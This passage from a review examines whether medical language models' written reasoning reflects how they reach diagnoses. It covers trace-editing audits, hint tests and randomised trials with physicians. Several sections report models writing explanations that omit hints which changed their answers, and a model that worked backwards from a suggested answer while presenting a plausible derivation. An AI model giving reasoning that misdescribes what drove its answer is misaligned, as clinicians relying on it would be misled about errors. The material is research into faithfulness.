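| Right → wrong | −1.88 | +0.38 | +0.25 |

When training turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the explanation became clearer and better organised while its medical content became worse. The clinicians rated the medical content lower, but they could see the correct answer. A doctor seeing a patient would have only the explanation, and the clearer writing could make the error harder to catch.

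Such reversals were common. The original model answered 491 of the 1,737 questions correctly and ClinMPO answered 562, a net gain of 71, but there was almost no correlation between which questions each got right. With no correlation at all, ClinMPO would have missed about 330 questions that the original model got right, and correctly answered about 400 that the original model missed. The questions were hard for the original model, so many of the correct answers that were lost were probably lucky guesses. Reversals would presumably be rarer on questions it could answer reliably.

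### A prompted model that physicians took for a person

A model can write reasoning that looks expert without any training on experts' reasoning traces. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes Dr. CaBot, a system that writes a case discussion in the style of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case conferences, where an expert physician works through a difficult case in front of colleagues.

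The researchers prompted OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model, with the discussions of two similar cases and told it to imitate their style. They did not fine-tune a model, despite the word "teaching" in the title. The system could search about 1.6 million abstracts of medical papers before writing. The researchers adjusted the prompts after physicians gave feedback on nine other cases, and discouraged bullet points and concluding sections because the published discussions lack them.

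Five internal medicine physicians, three of them still in specialist training, read 31 pairs of discussions, each with one by Dr. CaBot and one by the physician who originally discussed the case. They correctly identified the source of only 16 of the 62 texts. Guessing would have given about 31 correct answers, so they probably noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. One of them found "human speech patterns" in a discussion by Dr. CaBot and "AI speech patterns" in one by a physician.

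The readers also scored the discussions of 22 cases for overall quality, justification of the diagnoses, citations and how well they engaged a learner. Dr. CaBot scored higher than the published experts on all four. With only five readers, the size of its advantage is uncertain. But the study shows that a general model given two examples in its prompt can produce reasoning that physicians rate highly. High ratings for a model fine-tuned on expert reasoning are therefore weak evidence that it needed that training, unless the model is compared with a well-prompted general model.

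### Why raters disagree

Agreement between raters depends heavily on the rubric's questions. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, a 2024 review, gives examples of questions that studies have used, including "Does the answer contain any evidence of correct reasoning steps?" A lenient rater could answer yes for almost any reasoning trace, while a strict one might require every important step to be correct.

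More precise criteria make clinicians' ratings more reliable. Jiang and colleagues report that the reliability of IDEA's scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect, and that a revised version reached 0.84. In Lin and colleagues' study, clinicians marked defined types of error with the correct answer available, and their reliability ranged from 0.63 to 0.91 on similar measures. The infertility reviewers gave general scores from 1 to 5. Jiang and colleagues cite research on automated graders which found that combining subjective criteria with this kind of scoring was a major source of unreliability, and that splitting the criteria into yes-or-no questions improved agreement.

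Some disagreement between clinicians is legitimate. Two specialists may prefer different treatments for the same patient, or one may value a short explanation and the other a thorough one. A stricter rubric can suppress these differences without showing who is right.

Raters can also agree on a checklist score that gives too much weight to minor items. Jiang and colleagues describe a test by Ismail and colleagues, in which clinicians wrote 184 criteria for five difficult scenarios and weighted them by importance. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those critical to safety. If a checklist weighted every item equally, a trace for the woman with chest pain could omit the second blood test and still earn a high score, and two raters might agree perfectly on that score.

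### Good marks for reasoning written after the answer

The team behind the infertility models had already tested whether clinicians would accept machine-written traces. In *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 write reasoning for 200 patients with three prompts. One contained only instructions, another added five randomly chosen examples with brief reasoning, and the third added six varied examples that physicians had chosen and explained in depth.

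Senior clinicians rated the traces on logical clarity, use of key information and clinical accuracy, without knowing which prompt had produced each one. The six chosen examples led to significantly better ratings on all three, while the five random ones did not significantly improve ratings over instructions alone. The chosen examples were more varied and more deeply reasoned, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of variety and depth of reasoning. GPT-4o graded the same traces but did not detect the differences that the clinicians saw, which is a reason for caution about replacing clinicians with automated graders.

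The later infertility study cites this work as validation of its training traces. This support is indirect, because ChatGPT-4o wrote those traces, while the clinicians rated traces written by DeepSeek-R1.

In every case, Liu and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-R1 the physicians' diagnosis and treatment plan, and asked it for reasoning that connected the patient's findings to that plan. The reasoning traces could not describe how the model reached the decision, because the physicians had made it. The clinicians still clearly preferred some traces to others, so their ratings measured only how plausible the reasoning was.

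Even if every clinician gave the written reasoning full marks, the ratings would not establish whether it faithfully reflects how the model reached its diagnosis. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study and call for experiments that test faithfulness directly.

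## Experiments that test whether the written reasoning drives the diagnosis

To find out whether a diagnosis depends on the written reasoning, researchers have to change that reasoning or the case and rerun the model. For the woman with chest pain, they could reverse the ECG result in the written reasoning, or delete the nurse's "reflux?" from the record, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

Both methods date from 2023. Turpin and colleagues showed that hints in a prompt could change general models' answers without appearing in the models' explanations, and Lanham and colleagues cut and altered chains of thought to see whether the answers changed. Medical versions of these experiments have since produced conflicting results about how much the written reasoning matters, largely because researchers edited different things in different ways.

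### An audit of 14 models

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on 14 models: five general open models, four open models with extra medical training, two open models trained to reason at length, and three closed models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5). The open models had 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers took 200 questions from each of four medical question sets, applied 30 kinds of edit (17 to the trace and 13 to the question), and collected about 364,000 outputs.

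The question edits fell into six groups.

| Edit to the question | Example |
|---|---|
| Remove a fact | Delete one sentence of the case |
| Change age or sex | A 45-year-old becomes 75 or 5; "man" becomes "woman" |
| Add a distraction | Mention how much coffee the patient drinks |
| Negate a finding | "Reports fever" becomes "does not report fever" |
| Reverse severity | "Mild" becomes "severe"; "acute" becomes "chronic" |
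| Change the timing | "Yesterday" becomes "last year" |

Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. The model reasoned that acetazolamide does, and chose it. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic" and had the model answer the new question from scratch. Its new reasoning trace again discussed acute mountain sickness, and it again chose acetazolamide. They call this outcome decoupling, because neither the trace nor the answer reflected the change.

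Their main measure, the chain-decoupling rate, is the share of edits with that outcome. It covers 965 edits per model, which changed age or sex, negation, or severity. It includes only the 11 open models because the researchers had not stored the closed models' traces. The table shows all four possible outcomes for the whole group and for three models of the same size.

| Model | Trace registers edit, answer stays | Trace registers edit, answer changes | Trace does not register edit, answer stays (decoupling) | Trace does not register edit, answer changes |
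|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 open models | 7.6% | 2.9% | 72.9% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8% | 3.7% | 71.9% | 11.5% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 3.6% | 0.7% | 79.5% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 5.9% | 7.5% | 50.9% | 35.8% |

HuatuoGPT-o1, built on Llama 3.1 and trained on medical reasoning, is the closest of these to a model trained on diagnostic traces. Its high rate is not surprising, since supervised fine-tuning does not reward a trace for causing the answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a Llama model trained on general reasoning, had a much lower rate, but mostly because its answers often changed with no sign of the edit in the trace. The edit showed up in its trace in only 13.4% of cases, a smaller share than for plain Llama.

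The rates for individual models also depend on how the researchers decided that a trace had registered an edit. They first used a rule that searched the trace for the new wording. One of them checked the rule by labelling 150 examples by hand, and found that it caught 97% of the real updates but that about half of the updates it reported were false. Xu and colleagues therefore regard 72.9% as a low estimate. A language model that judged the meaning of each trace gave a similar overall rate, 74.3%, but it lowered HuatuoGPT-o1's rate to 70.9% and raised Llama's to 77.7%, which reversed their order. The audit therefore cannot show whether training on medical reasoning makes traces more or less decoupled.

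### Edits that leave the right answer unchanged

Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5% of them, both judged that the original answer was still right or that the matter was ambiguous. A good model should therefore have kept its answer in most cases. Acetazolamide may well be the best of the four options for chronic mountain sickness too, since the others were dexamethasone, digoxin and diltiazem.

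The case for decoupling therefore depends on the trace not mentioning the edit, but a sound trace may have no reason to mention it. Negation edits fitted only about 10% of the questions and severity edits about 14%, which implies that more than half of the edits behind the 72.9% changed a patient's age or sex. A careful physician could notice that a patient is 75 instead of 45, decide that this doesn't affect the choice of drug, and leave it out, but a model that did the same would count as decoupled. The mountain sickness trace is stronger evidence because it discussed a condition that the question no longer mentioned, but the overall rate combines errors like that with reasonable omissions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could consider an edit without mentioning it, and they rely on their other tests to rule this out.

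Some of the edited questions also made poor medical sense. One clinician considered 55% of them valid and the other 37%, and the stricter clinician rejected 27% outright. Automatically changing "presents with" to "does not present with" can leave a patient with no reason to see a doctor. A model may be behaving sensibly if it answers the question the author evidently meant.

The edits to age and sex also tested for unequal treatment. On MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions in which most cases give the patient's age, the open models' accuracy varied by 1 to 7 percentage points across the original and edited versions. This variation is fairly small, and some of it may be legitimate, because age and sex affect how likely many diseases are.

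A changed answer can be dangerous. The two clinicians examined 75 cases in which an edit had changed a model's answer and judged whether following the new answer would harm a patient. One considered 17% of the cases harmful and the other 33%, with 10 cases judged harmful by both. In the paper's example, a change to a patient's age or sex led a model to judge an illness resembling sepsis non-urgent. The researchers also tried to detect dangerous changes automatically by searching the answer options for words such as "sepsis" and "stroke". The search flagged only two of the 75 cases, because many of the harmful answers concerned treatment and did not name a serious disease.

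### What happened when the trace changed

In their second test, Xu and colleagues took each model's own reasoning trace, removed the final answer, edited the rest and had the model continue. They cut traces short, deleted or reordered steps, changed numbers, reworded phrases and inserted irrelevant sentences. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero, and 11 stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score. HuatuoGPT-o1's accuracy rose by 1.2 points after the edits.

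The third test compared answers with and without written reasoning. Asking for reasoning lowered accuracy by a median of 0.4 points across the nine open models not specially trained to reason. Xu and colleagues conclude from the three tests that the written reasoning largely does not drive the diagnosis.

However, accuracy can stay the same while many answers change, if as many become right as become wrong. Deleting one reasoning step changed Qwen2.5 7B's answer 15% of the time, while inserting an irrelevant sentence changed it only 3% of the time. The deleted steps therefore seem to have affected about one answer in eight, even though the model's accuracy did not change. Asking for reasoning also lowered accuracy by 12 points for Llama and 11 for Qwen2.5 7B, compared with not asking for it. The written reasoning therefore probably influenced the answers, unless the change of prompt lowered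 accuracy in some other way.

The edits were also milder than they sound. The paper describes one edit as replacing a "decisive token", but according to its appendix, the software picked a number at random and shifted it by between 1 and 7. The irrelevant sentences were about mathematics, including a reminder about the order of operations. No edit reversed the meaning of a medical statement. The model also had access to the question and could continue reasoning, so it could have restored whatever was missing.

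Results from cutting the trace are also hard to interpret because the remaining text may still include the conclusion. HuatuoGPT-o1 kept its answer after at least one of three cuts on 93% of questions, but one of those cuts left three quarters of the trace in place.

According to Jiang and colleagues, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by removing the steps of a trace one at a time. Only about 10% of the steps changed the model's prediction when removed, and removing steps improved predictions about as often as it harmed them. The study tested three closed models on multiple-choice questions.

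Removing one step at a time will underestimate how much the steps matter together. For example, a trace might give both sweating and diabetes as reasons to suspect a heart attack. Deleting either one might leave the answer unchanged because the other is enough, while deleting both would change it. Jiang and colleagues note that the test cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that duplicates another. Duplication can also occur inside the model. Barez and colleagues cite research in which blocking one internal route to an answer led another to take over. They also point to the risk of overestimating a step's importance, because an edited trace may be so unlike anything the model would write that the model's answer changes for that reason alone.

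### Changing one clinical fact

Edits to decisive medical facts gave a very different result. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested two medical models that answer questions about scans, LLaVA-Med and a four-billion-parameter version of MedGemma. Each model wrote its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o mini then changed one clinical detail in that reasoning, such as a lesion's size or presence, and stated which answer the edited version implied. The main results cover only edits that implied a different answer from the model's own, on questions with a fixed set of answers, mostly yes or no.

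The researchers either gave the edited text back to the model in the prompt, labelled "Evidence", or they put it in place of the model's own reasoning and let the model write only the answer.

| Share of answers that followed the edit | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Edited text labelled as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Edited text in place of the model's reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |

When the researchers reworded the reasoning without changing any medical fact and put it in the same place, only 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma's changed, so the answers were responding to the medical content. The difference between the two rows also shows that the results depend heavily on procedure, since LLaVA-Med's answers would look mostly decoupled from the written reasoning in one experiment and mostly faithful to it in the other. When the prompt described the edited text as the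 model's own earlier finding, LLaVA-Med followed it only 16% of the time.

The models also followed some types of edit more often than others. When the edited text replaced their reasoning, LLaVA-Med followed 86% of edits that changed whether a finding was present, and MedGemma followed 74%. They followed only 17% and 47% of edits that switched left and right. There were few of these edits (29 for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma), but the result means a radiologist who reads "left" in the reasoning cannot assume that the answer refers to the left. This is worrying because a mistake about the side can lead to an operation on the wrong part of the body.

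This experiment is better evidence than Xu and colleagues' trace edits that written reasoning *can* drive an answer, but the task made it easy for the reasoning to do so. The reasoning averaged 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, and the reasoning now includes the statement that it is normal in size, the model only has to repeat that statement. A diagnostic trace may contain a dozen findings over several paragraphs, and one altered finding would compete with all the others. No expert checked GPT-4o mini's assessment of what each edit implied. The experiment also shows how a model responds to reasoning that someone else has edited, which may differ from how it reached its original answer.

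Bhowal and colleagues required models to answer immediately after a decisive fact, while Xu and colleagues let models keep writing after a minor change. Neither experiment covered open-ended diagnosis. A fairer test of a diagnostic model would reverse a finding that should decide the case, let the model finish its differential diagnosis, and record whether the diagnosis changed and whether the model corrected the false finding in its written reasoning.

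### Diagnoses that appear before the reasoning ends

If a model settles on a diagnosis early, the rest of its trace may add length without affecting the answer. Adewuyi and colleagues found signs of this in MamaReason, a maternal and child health model they trained from Gemma 4, a general model with 31 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, its first attempt ended without a usable answer in 94 of 434 test cases, mostly because the model was still reasoning when it neared the 3,000-token limit.

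In 75 of those 94 unfinished traces, the model had already stated a diagnosis. When the researchers had it continue and give an answer, it gave the same diagnosis in 67 of the 75 cases. The exceptions included a child whose diagnosis changed from juvenile arthritis to osteosarcoma, a bone cancer. Many of the 75 traces had become repetitive. In 35 of them, the model asserted the diagnosis at least twice in the last 500 tokens, compared with 15 of the 340 traces that had produced an answer. A clinician might take the extra paragraphs for continued deliberation, although they rarely changed the diagnosis.

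These results provide little evidence about the text *before* the diagnosis, which the model may have needed to reach that diagnosis. The trace could even have driven the final answer to agree with it, because the model already had the stated diagnosis in its context when it continued.

The study's accuracy figures suggest that the reasoning helped. The 434 cases form 217 pairs of similar patients who differ in details that change the diagnosis, so a model has to respond to those details to get both right. After reinforcement learning, MamaReason diagnosed both patients correctly in 53.5% of pairs when it answered directly, and in 63.6% when it reasoned first and then completed any unfinished answers. Before reinforcement learning, it did so in 52.1% and 60.8% of pairs. If the researchers had counted unfinished attempts as wrong, reasoning would have appeared to lower accuracy by about 8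 points.

In each of these pairs, the change in the case requires a change in the answer, which was not true of most of Xu and colleagues' edits. MamaReason is also larger than any of the open models in their audit. The gain fits the argument, which Barez and colleagues discuss, that models rely on written steps when a problem is too hard to solve without them. It does not prove that the steps' medical content was responsible. Barez and colleagues also cite experiments outside medicine in which models solved more problems after producing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, so part of the benefit of reasoning may come from the extra computation.

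### Influences that the trace leaves out

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer and still omit other things that affected the answer, such as a nurse's note. The usual test is to add a hint to a question, select the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 open reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions, most of them not medical.

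The hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Chen and colleagues (2025) had earlier found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The closest equivalent to the nurse's note was a hint that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with a suggested answer, and the rate for these hints across Young's models was 53.9%.

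Reasoning models often write a long private draft before the answer that users see. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the drafts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A hospital product that shows clinicians only the final explanation could therefore hide an influence that the draft mentions. The percentages are uncertain, because three methods of classifying the same outputs gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Barez and colleagues also cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness.

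Defenders of traces reply that an explanation can be faithful without listing every influence. Barez and colleagues largely agree, since they require only the important causes. They draw on the philosopher Will Fleisher, who argued that an idealised account of a model can support real understanding even though it leaves things out. The defenders' argument is much weaker for the cases Young selected, because adding the hint changed the answer in every one. A clinician would want to know about any influence that strong, especially if it came from a colleague's guess.

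In a related distinction, Xu and colleagues call a trace *decorative* if it does not causally drive the answer, and *unfaithful* only if it also misdescribes what did. Suppose a model takes its diagnosis from the nurse's note and then lists the findings that fit reflux. The list is decorative. It is also unfaithful if the model claims to have reached the diagnosis from those findings, but not if it presents them simply as supporting evidence. Either way, the list could still be useful, because a doctor might notice that it omits the diabetes. Xu and colleagues claim to have shown only that traces are decorative, and leave open whether the traces mislead anyone.

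### Studies that compare traces without changing them

Some researchers have instead looked for signs of real reasoning in finished traces. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) used records from a large public hospital in Johannesburg, including scans and laboratory results. Pairs of specialists reviewed 300 cases and agreed on a diagnosis for each. Ten general-purpose models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI then diagnosed the same patients and explained their diagnoses. All ten models' diagnoses scored higher on average than those the hospital's doctors had recorded on the wards.

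A jury of three language models scored each output from 1 to 5 for its diagnosis and, separately, for its clinical reasoning. Across 3,033 outputs, the two scores correlated at 0.85 and never differed by three points or more. Bassett and colleagues treat the quality of the reasoning as a proxy for interpretability, and conclude that these results rule out "superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

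The correlation rules out the possibility that the models attached the same vague reasoning to every patient. But it would be just as high if a model chose its diagnosis first, by whatever means, and then wrote an argument for it, because an argument citing findings that support the right disease would earn a high score and an argument for the wrong disease would earn a low one. It is therefore impossible to tell from the scores whether the reasoning or the diagnosis came first.

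The scoring probably strengthened the correlation as well. The same jury gave both scores, and according to the paper's methods section, it saw the experts' diagnosis but neither the patient's record nor the experts' reasoning. It could not check whether the reasoning described the patient correctly, so agreement with the reference diagnosis was one of the few things it could use to judge it. Bassett and colleagues concede that fully answering whether models reason like physicians is beyond the scope of their study. They could get closer to an answer with the same records by removing a decisive test result and checking whether the diagnosis and the explanation changed together.

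Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, looked instead at whether models reason consistently across similar cases. Experts are thought to reuse a mental template for each kind of problem, so a cardiologist works through different chest pain cases in much the same way. If models did this, reading a few of a model's reasoning traces would help a hospital predict how it will handle similar patients.

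Patel collected 750 reasoning traces from five models that each diagnosed 50 difficult published cases under three prompts. GPT-5.4 converted each trace into a graph that links findings to the diagnoses they support or count against. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between graphs was 0.475 for clinically similar cases and 0.472 for dissimilar ones. Pairs of models that both diagnosed a case correctly had graphs about as similar (0.488) as pairs that both got it wrong (0.484).

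The models therefore showed no sign of a reusable template, but the measure might not have detected one. In Patel's own breakdown, the score depends almost entirely on the shape of the graphs, and shared findings and diagnoses contributed only about 0.3% of it. A version based on content alone found slightly more overlap between similar cases, but the overlap was tiny, and even two graphs extracted from the *same* trace scored only 0.43. The groups of similar cases were also broad. One contained five lung cases, for example, and two physicians' reasoning about different lung diseases might not have much in common either. Patel had no physicians' traces for comparison. The practical warning still seems sensible: a model that reasons well about one patient may not reason the same way about the next.

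### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the model's internal computation. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the model is already leaning towards "heart attack" before it has written any reasoning. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not be using it.

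Activation patching tests whether the written reasoning drives the diagnosis. Suppose a model attributes a woman's chest pain to reflux when her record includes a nurse's note reading "reflux?", but to a heart attack when the note is deleted. A researcher could run the model on the full record, then run it again without the note, replacing the activations at one point in the model with those from the first run. If the answer changes from "heart attack" back to "reflux", those activations carry the note's influence. Repeating this at different points could show whether the influence passes through the written steps or bypasses them.

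Barez and colleagues describe results from such methods outside medicine. Lindsey and colleagues gave a Claude model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but its activations showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find a step that would give that answer. In another test, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining an approximate sum with a more exact calculation. It then gave an explanation that would have looked correct to a reader, describing the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

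Barez and colleagues propose linking each written step in a chain of thought to the activations behind it, then testing whether those activations affect later steps and the answer. A chain of thought that passed would be at least partly genuine, although it could still leave out other causes of the answer. These tests take a lot of resources, and the more detailed methods do not scale well to the largest models. Altering activations can also have side effects that change the meaning of the text, and most methods analyse one token at a time, whereas a reasoning step is a sentence or longer. As a less demanding approach, Barez and colleagues suggest training a second model on examples to recognise chains of thought that do not drive the answer, but it is an open question whether that model would learn anything meaningful.

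In a review revised in October 2026, Jiang and colleagues found no clinical study that tested the causal role of a model's internal representations or measured how far they diverge from its written reasoning. They did not search exhaustively, so such work may exist. Medical models with public weights, such as MedFound, would be natural places to start. Hospitals that use a closed model cannot inspect its activations, but they can edit its input. They could measure how much the model relies on triage notes, without depending on its written reasoning, by removing the notes from a few hundred past records and counting how many diagnoses change.

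## Randomised trials of physicians assisted by diagnostic models

A model that diagnoses well on its own may still be little help to a physician, who may ignore its right answers or accept its wrong ones. Randomised trials measure how much a model helps by assigning physicians at random to work with or without it, so the groups should differ only in the help they get. In the main trials so far, physicians with a model scored between 2 and about 28 percentage points higher than physicians without one. In the trial of RaDaR, the rare disease model trained with both SFT and DPO, physicians who used the model were right more often, but they were also more often sure of a wrong diagnosis.

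### The RaDaR trial

In January 2026, Chen and colleagues used social media to recruit 84 physicians in internal medicine, paediatrics or neurology from 28 Chinese hospitals. They paired the physicians by department and experience and gave both members of each pair the same five cases. They randomly assigned one member to have access to the internet and RaDaR. The other, the control, had access only to the internet and was told not to use any language model.

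The cases came from the records of 50 patients with rare diseases at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, and each record stopped before the diagnosis or any decisive test. Physicians first diagnosed their five cases unaided, then tried again with the help they had been assigned. Reviewers marked the answers without knowing who had used RaDaR.

| | Internet alone (40 physicians) | Internet and RaDaR (36 physicians) |
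|---|---|---|
| Accuracy unaided | 11.50% | 13.33% |
| Accuracy with assigned help | 28.00% | 49.44% |
| Minutes per case | 3.69 | 3.82 |
| Helpfulness, rated out of 5 | 3.36 | 4.19 |
| Calibration error | 0.39 | 0.48 |

RaDaR's advantage of 21.44 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.20 to 31.68) amounts to about one more correct diagnosis in every five cases, with no significant difference in time. The control group's accuracy rose by 16.5 points on the second attempt without any model, so a study with no control group would have attributed a gain of 36 points to RaDaR.

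The analysis excludes eight physicians who did not finish. If each group started with the planned 42, six dropped out of the RaDaR group and two out of the control group. Excluding them could not account for the whole difference between the groups. Even if the six had scored zero and the two had scored 100%, the RaDaR group would still have led by 42% to 31%.

The marking was fairly generous because a closely related disease counted as correct. The paper also describes the measure in two ways, as giving the correct final diagnosis and as including it in a list of candidates. If lists counted, a physician could have scored by copying RaDaR's suggestions without choosing one.

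The trial tested only the finished RaDaR, so it cannot show how much SFT or DPO contributed. No group used a general-purpose model, although gpt-oss-120b had come within five points of RaDaR on a larger set of records from the same hospital. Physicians might have done almost as well with it.

### More right answers and more confident errors

After each case, physicians rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated each physician's calibration error:

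Calibration error = (1/5) Σᵢ |*c*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ|

Here *c*ᵢ is the physician's confidence in case *i*, and *a*ᵢ is 1 if the diagnosis was right and 0 if it was wrong. Complete confidence gives an error of 1 for a case if the diagnosis was wrong and 0 if it was right. The average error was 0.48 with RaDaR and 0.39 without it (P = 0.02).

This difference is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, because the measure also depends on accuracy. A physician who knows their overall accuracy, *p*, but cannot tell which of their answers are right would state a confidence of *p* every time. Their expected calibration error would be 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.40 at 28% accuracy and 0.50 at 49%, close to the trial's figures. The error could therefore have risen because accuracy moved closer to 50%, even if the physicians' confidence had not become less realistic.

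More worryingly, physicians with RaDaR gave 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses a confidence of 4 or 5, compared with 27.1% in the control group. Given the number of cases in each group, that is 60 of 91 wrong diagnoses with RaDaR and 39 of 144 without it.

| Of every 100 cases | Internet alone | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 28.0 | 49.4 |
| Wrong, with low or moderate confidence | 52.5 | 17.2 |
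| Wrong, with high confidence | 19.5 | 33.3 |

RaDaR reduced the total number of errors but increased the number of confident ones. This matters for safety because doubt often leads a doctor to order another test or ask a colleague. A doctor who suspects reflux in the woman with chest pain but isn't sure may still order the blood test that reveals her heart attack, while one who is sure may send her home. In a clinic, confident errors would therefore be more likely than doubtful ones to go uncorrected.

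The difference in confident errors is an exploratory finding, because Chen and colleagues designed the trial to measure accuracy and described this difference without testing its significance. Each physician also contributed up to five answers, so a few very confident physicians could have had a large effect. The trial does not show what raised their confidence, which could have been RaDaR's reasoning trace, its list of diseases, or just having a second source that agreed with them. Chen and colleagues treat the result as a reason to build safeguards against overconfidence before anyone deploys the model.

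### Other models trained for diagnosis

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested an early version of Google's AMIE. They had fine-tuned it on medical questions, conversations and summaries of records, including 191 exam questions with step-by-step reasoning written by clinical experts. Twenty internal medicine physicians worked through 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two physicians read each case with access to search engines and reference works, and one of them, chosen at random, could also use AMIE.

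| | Right disease in a list of up to ten | Right disease ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with search | 44.4% | 24.3% |
| Physicians with AMIE | 51.7% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

AMIE helped physicians think of the right disease but hardly helped them choose it. Their lists of possible diagnoses were also slightly longer with AMIE (7.6 diseases on average, against 6.9 with search). In interviews, some physicians said that their follow-up questions could lead AMIE towards conclusions that the evidence did not support. McDuff and colleagues also found that physicians tended to stick to the diagnoses they had made before seeing AMIE's suggestions.

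*A generalist medical language model for disease diagnosis assistance* reports a study of physicians assisted by MedFound, which supports a more modest claim than the RaDaR trial. MedFound's developers concluded that it could feasibly help physicians, but a model can fit into physicians' work without improving on the resources they already use.

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how physicians respond to a model's mistakes. It tests PULSE, an agent built from a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on medical knowledge and then on medical reasoning. PULSE proposes diagnoses, searches the medical literature for evidence on them, and revises its answer. On 82 difficult endocrinology cases, its first choice was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 65.9% for the one senior specialist in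 the study and an average of 34.6% for five junior specialists.

The five junior specialists then reviewed PULSE's output and diagnosed the same cases again. Their scores rose from between 14.6% and 46.3% to between 47.6% and 56.1%. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors, but occasionally replaced a correct diagnosis with an incorrect one from PULSE. No control group reviewed the cases a second time without PULSE, so some of the improvement may have come from the second review itself.

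Six other physicians had PULSE's output from the start. The three specialists scored between 45.1% and 59.8%, and the three residents (doctors still in specialist training) between 48.8% and 62.2%. Residents working without PULSE averaged 23.4%, but they were different people, and the paper describes no random assignment.

PULSE's first choice was wrong in 35 of the 82 cases. Huang and colleagues' percentages imply that each of the five specialists who reviewed its output afterwards was also wrong in at least 32 of those 35, so their review provided little protection against the model's errors. The physicians who had the output from the start got between 3 and 14 of the 35 right, but they also missed between 6 and 20 of the cases PULSE got right. Huang and colleagues suggest that early access preserved independent judgement, but the groups were too small to separate the effect of timing from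 differences between the physicians, and many of the 35 cases may have been hard for anyone.

Some of those errors followed patterns that clinicians could learn to recognise. PULSE tended to diagnose a rarer or more complex form of a disease than the evidence justified, and to suggest cancer when a patient had a mass or a severely abnormal test result.

### Trials of general-purpose models

The best-known early trial found almost no benefit from giving physicians GPT-4. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six unpublished vignettes based on real patients. All could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did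 not know which group a physician was in scored the whole answer, so the result reflects the written reasoning as well as the diagnosis.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). Sánchez points out that the interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt that the researchers had refined, scored 92%. The trial did not test why physicians failed to gain from a model that outscored them. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

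*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, used the same vignettes and scoring with 70 clinicians and a specially prompted version of GPT-4. Clinicians pasted the whole case into the model, which gave its own analysis and then compared it with theirs, listing agreements and disagreements and criticising each diagnosis. One group saw the model's analysis before answering. The other group answered first using conventional resources, then pasted in the case with their answers and could revise those answers.

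Clinicians who saw the model's analysis first averaged 85%. The second group averaged 75% before using the model and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 75% is the stronger evidence because the groups were randomly assigned, while the rise from 75% to 82% includes the benefit of a second attempt. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the second group's revisions improved the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Almost everyone in both groups said the model's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses, including some whose answers had got worse.

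The largest gain came from a trial in Pakistan, described in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. LUMS, the lead researcher's university, reports that the study has since appeared in *Nature Health*. Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 60 physicians to use conventional resources with or without GPT-4o, and 58 finished. They had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes. The average reasoning score was 71.4% with GPT-4o and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. But the physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases, which Qazi attributes to warning signs and contextual details that the model seemed to miss.

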